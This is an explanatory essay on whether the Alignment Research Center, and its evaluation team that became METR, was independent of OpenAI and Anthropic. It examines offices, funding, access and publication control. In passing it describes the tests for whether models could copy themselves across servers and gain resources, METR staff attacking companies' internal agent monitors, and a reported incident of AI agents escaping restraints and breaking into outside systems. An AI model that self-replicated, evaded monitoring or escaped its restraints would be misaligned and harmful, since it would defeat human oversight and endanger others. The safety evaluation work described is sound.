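# The Alignment Research Center's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the question of its independence

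## What ARC was, and what it means for an evaluator to be independent

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small American nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded it in 2021. In 2022 and 2023 a team inside ARC, called ARC Evals, also tested models from two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, for dangerous abilities. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR, at the end of 2023, and ARC went back to working only on theory. Christiano's past job at OpenAI, and the posts connected with both companies that he has held since, raise the question of how far outsiders can rely on ARC's reports on their models.

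OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT and the GPT models, is a for-profit company (OpenAI Group PBC) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models.

### The theoretical half

Christiano (2021), in *Announcing the alignment research center*, described ARC as a nonprofit for "intent alignment research". Intent alignment is the narrow aim of making a system try to do what its operator wants, whether or not it can succeed. In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu, and hoped to hire one or two more. In *ARC is hiring!*, it sought people who could design algorithms, prove theorems and formalise concepts, and pointed them to its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* as an example of its method. A researcher proposes a training strategy, then looks for a counterexample, a conceivable case in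 which the strategy would fail. ARC wanted strategies that would keep working however large the models grew and whatever happened inside them.

The work in 2026 is more mathematical but of the same kind. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives one ARC researcher's account. The usual way to learn how a neural network behaves is to run it on many inputs and average the results. Such sampling can miss a catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in a billion inputs. ARC's researchers want to calculate the average from the network's weights, the numbers set by training, instead. They conjecture that for any type of network, some such calculation does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For one simple type, the multilayer perceptron, they have an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

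None of this work requires help from an AI company. Anyone can generate a random network on an ordinary computer, and Winer suggests handing further cases to academics who know other kinds of computation. The work would need a company's help later, if the theory succeeds, because the last stages of the plan involve watching a powerful model as it trains and then correcting it. Only the model's developer could do that or let somebody else do it.

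### The evaluation half

In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes to start a different kind of project, which became ARC Evals. By 19 July she was looking for helpers (Barnes 2022, *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)*). Before the separation, ARC Evals named Anthropic and OpenAI on its home page as its current partners and said it was exploring others.

Its main interest was "autonomous replication", or whether a model could survive on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The researchers put the model in a loop that repeatedly asked for its next action, and gave it tools for running code and using a web browser. They set it a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server. If a proposed step was safe and legal, they carried it out and returned the result to the model. If it could do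 harm, they simulated the result. For example, if the model tried to email a stranger, a researcher would receive the email and reply as the stranger. When the model got stuck, they made small changes to the instructions and tried again.

A paying customer could do much of this with a model already on sale, but before a model's release, only the company can give testers access to it. The company also decides whether testers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further to overcome weaknesses that might be hiding an ability. ARC Evals listed the lack of fine-tuning as one reason its tests were not yet robust. So ARC's theorists could work for years without speaking to OpenAI or Anthropic, but its evaluators needed the goodwill of the companies they were assessing.

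ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed" from ARC's other work, an arrangement that can keep confidential facts about a model from colleagues who do not need them. ARC's leadership was still involved. Barnes ran the project, but Christiano advised it as ARC's chief executive, so any tie he had to an AI company also connected the evaluation team to that company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also advised the project.

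ARC Evals called its work early-stage and experimental, and said it had not yet completed an evaluation that it considered authoritative. But it was also thinking about safety standards that companies might adopt voluntarily, and about certifying the companies that met them. It held that a developer should not decide alone whether to build or release a model that carried a significant risk of global catastrophe. A body with that role would need far more public trust than a research group running trials.

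### The separation

According to METR's *Research*, ARC published an update on its evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude on 17 March 2023, when the evaluators were still part of ARC. On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it planned to leave ARC and become a separate organisation in the coming months. On 4 December it took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, and described the move as the end of an "incubation period" at ARC. The September and December dates come from *Updates*, METR's index of its posts.

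METR has continued the evaluation work on a larger scale. In 2026 it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. It also sent staff to attack the systems each company uses to monitor its AI agents internally. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners alongside the original two, OpenAI and Anthropic.

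ARC does none of this now. Christiano describes it as a nonprofit developing methods for "white-box analysis" of neural networks, the study of their inner workings. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who is also its executive director, its president and one of its three board members. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation as well, but he kept his post at ARC. Patel (2026) still introduced him as its head in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview of 16 November.

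These dates matter for any claim about ARC's independence because ARC did not test the OpenAI and Anthropic models that METR tested in 2024 or later. Nor could a post that Christiano accepted in 2026 have placed him under a duty to OpenAI during the GPT-4 tests. The new post may still affect ARC today, for instance in which problems it takes up or what its staff feel free to say about OpenAI, but it cannot distort ARC's evaluations, because ARC no longer carries them out.

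### Four questions about an evaluator

An evaluator may be independent in one respect and dependent in another. Four questions cover most of what matters here: who holds office where, who pays, who controls access, and who decides what is published. All four draw on safeguards that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for outside assessment of AI companies. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so evaluators helped write the safeguards proposed for their own field. Those safeguards are still stricter than the practice the paper describes.

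Offices matter because directors and trustees owe duties to the bodies they serve, and because people who have worked together, or hope to, may go easy on one another. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they examine, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. They concede that experts are few and that a long wait may rule out too many of them. As a compromise, they would let a recent company employee do a narrow technical job under someone else's lead, with any such exception disclosed prominently. They have in mind cases like ARC in 2022, a very small organisation whose founder had left OpenAI the year before.

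Payment is the most familiar concern. In other fields, an auditor's independence is in doubt when more than about 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees come from one client. Brundage and colleagues add that a fee should never depend on the result, and that even a fixed fee leaves a problem, because the auditor may want to be hired again. Support can also come in kind. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units by which companies meter and sell use of their models.

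A company that controls access to its models can make an evaluator dependent on it without paying it anything. An evaluator who fears losing early access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, and a well-funded evaluator may fear this as much as a poor one. The company can also give the evaluator too little time, or a version of the model that differs from the one it later releases. In established auditing, if a client withholds records without good reason, the auditor normally says so and qualifies the opinion. Brundage and colleagues want the same rule for AI. The rule works only if the auditor is free to report the refusal.

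That freedom is part of the question of who decides what is published. Brundage and colleagues found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that drew on non-public information, usually under confidential contracts. Some company involvement is reasonable, such as correcting a factual error or keeping back details that would help an attacker. It becomes a problem when readers cannot tell a correction from a deletion, so the paper recommends recording the company's responses. Even the existence of an evaluation can be kept secret. Under the strictest level in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working with, and they refer to it by a codename. Outsiders then cannot count the evaluations that ended without a report.

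### Being unbiased and being seen to be unbiased

The four questions rest on a distinction that accountants have long drawn between independence of mind and independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind when their opinion follows only from the evidence. Independence in appearance depends on what a sensible outsider who knew the facts would have reason to believe about the auditor's judgment.

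A company audit shows why both are needed. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and shareholders and lenders, who cannot inspect the books, rely on an auditor to check them. If the auditor owns shares in the company, the auditor may still be scrupulous and the accounts may still be correct, but the shareholders cannot tell, and they know that bad news would cost the auditor money. The profession therefore forbids the shareholding rather than trying to find out whether it affected the auditor's judgment.

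The 2012 edition of the *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, issued by the profession's international ethics board (IESBA), sets out a procedure for this. An accountant must identify any threats to his or her objectivity and judge how serious they are. If a threat is too serious, the accountant must look for safeguards that would remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. The test is what "a reasonable and informed third party" would be likely to conclude after weighing the facts available at the time, so the accountant's own clear conscience is not enough.

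An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. One with no ties to a developer may still be careless or too deferential to clever engineers, while one with many ties may be severe. METR addresses both kinds in its stated policy, where it promises "accurate and impartial" assessments and says it will disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". If ARC is judged by the same standard, Christiano's good faith, however real, cannot count as evidence of its independence, because outsiders could not check it.

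No code of this kind bound AI evaluators in 2022 and 2023, so it would be unfair to blame ARC Evals for breaking one. As late as December 2025, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. But the accountants' test is a fair guide to how much readers can rely on ARC Evals' findings.

### What a tie can prove

A board seat, a grant or a friendship shows that someone had an incentive, but not that the incentive changed a finding. Similarly, a contract clause that lets a company block a report proves that the company had that power, but whether the company ever used it is a separate question. Proof that a company paid an evaluator nothing rules out one incentive, but the evaluator may still want continued access.

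Results are better evidence of an evaluator's independence, though a favourable result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model really cannot copy itself to new servers, an honest evaluator and a compliant one would both report that, so readers can't tell from the report which kind of evaluator wrote it. An unwelcome finding is stronger evidence. METR reported in 2026 that its staff had found new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an evaluator who depends on access can publish only praise. Worse findings may have stayed private, however, and METR's findings in 2026 don't establish that ARC was independent in 2023.

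Showing that a company's influence had changed a finding would require evidence from inside the work, such as a draft that differed substantively from the published text, test logs that contradicted the summary, or testimony from someone who was there. A second team with the same access to the same model could also repeat the test. A different result would show that one of the two teams was wrong, but not why.

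## The offices ARC's leaders held at OpenAI, Anthropic and in government

Christiano has worked for OpenAI, served as an Anthropic trustee and tested AI models for the US government. The dates he held these positions matter as much as the titles in judging the independence of ARC's evaluations.

### From OpenAI to ARC

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. His best-known work there was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer.

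Barnes and Jacob Hilton, now ARC's vice-president of research, also came from OpenAI. So when ARC Evals tested GPT-4, Barnes and Christiano were assessing a former employer's model.

An evaluator who once worked for a developer may trust old colleagues too readily if they left on good terms, or look harder for faults if they left because the company seemed careless. Past employment can also be useful, since a former employee knows how the developer works and which questions to ask. Christiano's duties as an OpenAI employee ended in 2021, before ARC Evals existed, and his next announced office there came five years later.

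### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic named Christiano as one of the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative chaired the trust. The other trustees were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who each headed a charity. Anthropic's board chose all five after a year-long search. They served one-year terms, and the trustees were to elect future members.

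Anthropic designed the Trust to counter the strong reasons company law gives directors to put stockholders' returns first. Stockholders normally elect directors and can remove and sue them. Anthropic expects AI to have very large effects, good and bad, on people who own no shares in the company and have no contract with it. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh those people's interests against profit, but that legal form makes them answerable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created Class T shares, which only the Trust can hold and which it uses to elect and remove directors.

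Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would at first elect one of the company's five directors, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees must consult the company on certain matters, including the choice of new trustees. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some, for instance to protect its customers' confidentiality.

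The Trust shares the company's purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and its trustees must see that Anthropic balances profit against that purpose. They have no financial stake in the company. Their role is closer to a supervisor's than an employee's, but it still gives them a part in governing Anthropic, which an outside evaluator of its models would not normally have.

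### Whether the Trust has real power

Critics doubt that the trustees could act against the stockholders' wishes. Most changes to the Trust need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can make changes without it. Anthropic defends this "failsafe" by arguing that the Trust is an experiment, and that people rarely get such things right the first time. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats, which makes the arrangement harder to undo as the stakes grow. Critics worry that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who know about it may avoid provoking them.

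*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes the company's charter, which was obtained from the State of Delaware. To change the Trust's rights in the charter, Anthropic needed a stockholder vote and the votes of at least 75 per cent of its board, or four directors on a board of five. Once the Trust had elected three of the five, the other two could not reach four votes without at least two of the Trust's choices. But while the Trust had elected one director or none, the other directors could reach four votes on their own. The board vote therefore gave the Trust little protection in its early days, when Christiano served.

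A separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, might give stockholders other ways to intervene. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops found nothing in the latest charter that would let stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished agreement (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). By then the Trust elected four of the board's seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. The Trust and the stockholders therefore had three directors each, and the chief executive was entitled to break a tie.

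Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust keeps the right to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly receive one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Formally, the Trust could therefore outlast the founders' control. But the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that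 the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and that it looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported that Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November.

Of the five founding trustees, only Shah remained by then. A rule against holding shares does not stop trustees from later taking jobs at the company. One of the founders' successors, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

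The dispute over the Trust's power matters less for ARC than it might seem, because the concern is that Anthropic might have influenced Christiano. A trustee can grow loyal to a company, or reluctant to embarrass it, even if the trustee's vote counts for little.

### How long the two roles overlapped

ARC's account of the GPT-4 and Claude tests is dated 17 March 2023, six months before Anthropic announced the trustees on 19 September. For the 76 days from that announcement until ARC Evals became METR on 4 December, Christiano was both a trustee and the head of the organisation that contained the evaluators. ARC Evals also announced its plan to leave ARC on 19 September, so the overlap was already expected to end when it became public.

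The trustees may have taken office earlier. Anthropic created the Class T shares when it closed its Series C funding round, and promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The charter set the final deadline at 24 May 2027, which suggests that the four years began around 24 May 2023. If Christiano became a trustee then, the overlap lasted nearly 28 weeks. Anthropic's announcement does not give the date the trustees took office, so the overlap probably lasted between 11 and 28 weeks.

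Even the longer period begins after ARC had published its results, but Christiano may already have been a candidate by then. A year-long search that ended by September 2023 must have begun by September 2022, so it may well have been under way while ARC Evals was testing Claude. Anthropic did not say in its announcement when it first approached him. The date matters because someone who hopes for a post has a reason not to displease the body that fills it. If Anthropic approached him before 17 March, readers of ARC's results would have had good reason to want to know.

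Christiano's fellow trustee Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. ARC's conflict was at least as direct, since a team inside it had tested Anthropic's model. But METR left ARC that same month and took the evaluations with it, and Christiano remained a trustee until April 2024.

The Trust does not seem to have elected a director while Christiano was a trustee. In 2021 Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the Trust, a committee, into its investment documents, and it did not expect that committee to elect its first director until 2023. When two more founding trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) credited them with helping to appoint Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board. Kreps stepped down in May 2026 after two years, as loops noted, so he joined in about May 2024, the month after Christiano left. Christiano may have helped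 in the search for Kreps, but as a trustee he probably never voted to put anyone on Anthropic's board.

### In government

Christiano left the Trust to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to his NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), he would design and run tests of the most advanced models, especially for abilities that bear on national security. He would also contribute to guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks.

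The job could require him to judge both OpenAI, his former employer, and Anthropic, whose Trust he had just left. He had resigned as a trustee, but he had no break between serving in Anthropic's governance and testing models for the government. NIST's profile of him does not mention a recusal from matters involving either company. That proves little, because a short public biography would not normally include a government employee's ethics agreement.

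Any arrangements the government made for him would matter to people relying on the government's tests, but they could not have affected ARC's evaluations, which had ended four months earlier.

### The return to ARC and the seat at OpenAI

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. He planned to focus on its theoretical research for the next six months, and gave that research about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI made the researchers' work obsolete. He still worked one day a week for the government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. He also planned to spend some time advising governments and AI developers.

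On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI. The committee's job includes approving new model releases, according to Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026). Christiano is a director only of the Foundation. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, although Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining both boards.

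Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board is a closer tie than his former role as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, but the Trust's share carries no right to the company's profits. As a director of the Foundation, Christiano helps run the body that controls OpenAI. The Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the charity he has a duty to serve benefits financially when the company does well.

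The Foundation announced that Christiano, in his work at CAISI, will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations also covers models from OpenAI's competitors. An OpenAI director who tested Anthropic's next model for the government would have an interest in the result. The recusal also keeps Christiano from testing models, which was a large part of what the government hired him to do. The announcement does not specify whether he may work on general safety standards, which would apply to OpenAI as well as other developers.

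The Foundation's announcement does not mention any recusal at ARC, or whether Christiano is paid for the board seat or holds equity in OpenAI, including any he might have kept from his years as an employee. ARC no longer tests models, so it does not face the most obvious conflict, but others could arise. Christiano would have duties to both organizations if ARC wanted access to an OpenAI model for its research, or if its results cast doubt on OpenAI's safety methods. ARC's board has three members, so the other two could decide such a question without him.

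On the day of the appointment, Christiano said he was joining because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI if it "rises to the occasion". He put that risk at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years, and described the figures as subjective. He did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wanted developers to share evidence about the risks and to slow down where necessary. He also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

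His public warnings have become sharper since then. In a November interview with Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year at about 10 per cent, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. He wanted them to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the results from theft, which he expected to take at least months and possibly a year. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He spoke as a private citizen, not on behalf of the board.

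These statements are good evidence that the board seat has not silenced him. Few directors say in public that their company's security is poor and that it should halt work central to its business. But he criticised Anthropic in the same terms, and OpenAI knew his strong views about the danger when it appointed him. Open disagreement with a particular decision of his own committee, such as the release of a model, would be stronger evidence. Outsiders may never see such disagreement, because boards usually keep their discussions confidential.

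OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said that Christiano's experience would strengthen the board's oversight, and the Foundation described him as "an independent voice". Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch report, linked the appointment to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their restraints and broken into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing. Begeek, a French technology site, called the appointment a very political signal and not a reassuring one.

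That suspicion and Christiano's stated reasons could both be true. A company under attack over safety benefits from having a well-known critic on its board, even if the critic joined to change the company. It also benefits from ARC's reputation, since the Foundation listed founding ARC among his credentials.

### What a list of offices can prove

The dates rule out some simple accusations. Christiano held no announced office at OpenAI when ARC Evals tested GPT-4, and Anthropic had apparently not yet created the Trust's shares when ARC published its results on Claude. But Christiano did have a real conflict for at least 11 weeks in 2023, when he had a role in Anthropic's governance while leading the organisation that housed its evaluators. Under the accountants' test, a reasonable outsider would want to know what safeguards applied in those weeks.

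A list of offices doesn't show whether Christiano stayed out of ARC's discussions about Anthropic, or out of the Trust's discussions about evaluations. Minutes or a written recusal would show that. The list also omits work without a title, such as the advice Christiano planned to give AI developers in 2026, which could bring him as close to a company as his trusteeship did.

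## Funders, payment and personal connections

ARC depended on charitable grants, and none of the grants on public record came from an AI company. But some of its main donors had also given money to OpenAI or invested in Anthropic.

### Who paid for ARC

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, lists two grants to ARC totaling $1,515,000. The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $1.25 million. The largest sums came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In SFF's funding rounds, a changing group of assessors recommends applicants to donors.

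| Date or round | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | General support |
| 2022 | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000 | Later returned |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 | General support over two years |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn, through SFF | $2,179,000 | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn, through SFF | $3,247,000 | General support of the evaluation team |
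| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | $197,000 | General support |

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, ARC announced that the FTX grant belonged morally, "if not legally", to the exchange's customers or creditors. It had not yet spent most of the money, so it set $1.25 million aside. By 2024 it had paid this to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022). ARC also wrote that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's November grant was also for $1.25 million, so it may have been meant as a replacement, but Open Philanthropy does not give that as a reason.

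Excluding the FTX grant, Tallinn supplied about 78 per cent of the money listed for 2022 and 2023. ARC may have had other donors, so his share of its actual income may have been lower. The grants were for general support, so ARC did not have to produce a particular evaluation or result to receive them. A donor who disliked a result could still decline to give again.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

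Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). He invested again in April 2022, in a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). So the largest known donor to ARC Evals was also an early investor in one of the two companies whose models it tested. An alarming report on Claude could have cost him money, and evaluators who hoped for another grant had a reason to consider that.

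Some evidence suggests that Tallinn would not have wanted a lenient report. His priorities guide SFF's assessors, though the assessors can also support applications outside those priorities. His money has also gone to critics of AI companies. In 2025 SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, the blog that examined Anthropic's charter. In 2026 it recommended just over $1 million of his money for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. A donor mainly concerned with protecting his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to fund either. Still, an evaluator might have misjudged what he wanted, and readers of a report on Claude would have had reason to ask about his shares.

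Bankman-Fried also funded both organizations in 2022, when his foundation gave to ARC and he led Anthropic's funding round. But this could hardly have affected the account of the Claude tests that ARC published in March 2023. By then FTX was bankrupt, ARC had decided to return the money, and Bankman-Fried could not offer more.

Open Philanthropy's money is also linked to Anthropic. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) records the larger of the two grants. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round.

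The link to OpenAI is older and came through a donation. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. The grant gave Open Philanthropy no share in OpenAI's profits, and the last payment was due before ARC existed. But Open Philanthropy still had a reputation to protect, because a reassuring report on GPT-4 would have made its grant look wiser.

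All the investments described here were in Anthropic. If they influenced ARC Evals, they would have encouraged it to be lenient with Claude, not with GPT-4. Someone who owns part of Anthropic might welcome bad news about a competitor's model. The donors' shareholdings therefore give little reason to suspect that ARC was lenient with OpenAI.

### Karnofsky's marriage and his advice to ARC Evals

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when it made its 2022 grants to ARC, and he advised ARC Evals. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, who previously worked at OpenAI.

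Karnofsky disclosed on his blog that his wife owned equity in both companies, and said that he was going to explore work on AI safety standards. A reader asked him how he would handle the conflict, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing such relationships in 2017. Karnofsky replied that his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict if he was not sure that the other person knew.

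He also planned to discuss the conflict before taking any formal role. He thought he might end up giving advice without formal powers, or might decide that he could not work on standards at all. For now he was exploring options and giving "non-authoritative advice", which he considered appropriate. He added that many people advising on standards would be employees of AI companies, whose conflicts were more direct than his.

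Anthropic could have gained influence over ARC through this marriage, but it could not have sent ARC money that way, because the grants came from Open Philanthropy's donors. Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, which could fund ARC or refuse to, and his household would gain if Anthropic did well, even if his wife kept her pledge in full. But Open Philanthropy supplied only about a fifth of ARC's listed funding for 2022 and 2023. It had also committed most of that money for two years in November 2022, so it did not soon have to decide whether to renew its support.

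Karnofsky could influence ARC Evals more directly through his advice than through the grants. An adviser can affect which tests a team runs and how it describes the results without controlling its budget. When Karnofsky disclosed his marriage at the start of a meeting, the people there could take it into account, but readers of the team's reports could not. To do so, they would have needed to know what he advised on and whether he stayed out of discussions about Claude.

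Open Philanthropy's brief descriptions of the two grants do not mention the marriage or say whether Karnofsky took part in the decisions. Given the organization's policy since 2017, the omission is weak evidence either way.

Christiano also had a personal connection to Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive. The two lived together in the mid-2010s, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant, both men were working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy. The head of ARC was therefore assessing the work of a former colleague and housemate when ARC Evals tested Claude.

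### Anthropic's promise of an independent evaluator

On 8 March 2023, nine days before ARC published its account of the GPT-4 and Claude tests, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check. It would develop models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It would also allow an "independent, external organization" to evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

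About a year later, a commenter on an online forum asked whether METR was meant to be that organisation. The commenter cited Open Philanthropy's $1,515,000 and Karnofsky's marriage, and concluded that METR could not accurately be called independent, but conceded that no other candidate seemed better placed to do the work.

The commenter's total is correct, but the money went to ARC in 2022, before METR was a separate organisation. METR's partial list of its current supporters does not include Open Philanthropy. The argument is therefore stronger against ARC Evals in early 2023 than against METR a year later. The commenter also left out a more direct financial tie. Tallinn, who had himself invested in Anthropic, gave the evaluation team alone more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave the whole of ARC.

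It is also unclear whether Anthropic had given METR the job. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its past work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as "informal" pilots, for which the companies had provided some non-public access and computing credits. METR thought outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, but said it did not yet have them. So even if the commenter is right about METR's ties, Anthropic may not have broken its promise.

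The lack of a better candidate does not make METR independent, but if Anthropic had waited for experts with no connection to the company or its investors, it might have had no outside testing at all. Critics could more practically ask that METR disclose its ties in each report and that a second team with different funders repeat the most important tests.

### METR's rules on money

METR has since adopted stricter rules than ARC is known to have had. It refuses money from AI companies, and also donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models. Without this second rule, a company's well-paid staff could fund METR even though the company could not. The words "at the direction of" also appear to cover an employee who asks a charitable fund to make the donation. METR's *Why donate?* says that a wide range of independent supporters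 keeps its evaluations trustworthy. The ban on employee donations supplements METR's published conflict of interest policy.

METR's published restrictions on donations bar Anthropic employees from giving even small sums but do not mention investors, so an early backer of the company may give hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2026 SFF recommended $775,000 of Tallinn's money for METR and listed a further $1,426,000 separately. METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021.

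However, METR relies on these donors much less than ARC Evals did. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors based at TED, the conference organisation. The group includes the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. The $17 million was part of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND on tests for dangerous AI abilities, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

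In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Tallinn's 2026 funding, even including the part listed separately, equals about 3 per cent of that. But METR's list of supporters does not show how much each one gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether any single donor provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its funding. For an auditor, relying on one client for that much income raises doubts about independence.

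Free tokens are harder to judge. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that stopped supplying them would disrupt METR's other work as well as its testing of that company's models. METR could make the dependence easier to assess by publishing what the tokens would have cost. It could also start paying for some of them, which its recent fundraising may make affordable.

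### Whether companies should pay for evaluations

Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that AI evaluation should model itself on larger, well-established industries. Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until the field is developed enough for other arrangements to look promising.

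Under its rules for limiting conflicts of interest, Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result and any work that would misrepresent its findings. Staff with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also refuses any grant or investment beyond the agreed fee from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Charging for evaluations has advantages. A contract can oblige the company to provide access and enough time, which METR's informal pilots did not guarantee. The evaluator's income grows with the amount of testing, and charities do not have to subsidise some of the world's richest companies. But very few companies develop frontier models, so each is likely to provide a large part of a paid evaluator's income, and an evaluator that upsets one may struggle to replace that income.

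An evaluator funded by donations can keep its income even if it loses a company's goodwill. But its donors may have financial interests, as Tallinn did, or strong opinions. People often give to AI safety organisations because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator that depends on them may feel pressure to find danger. For ARC Evals, that pressure would have worked against any temptation to protect Anthropic's investors, and outsiders can't tell which was stronger.

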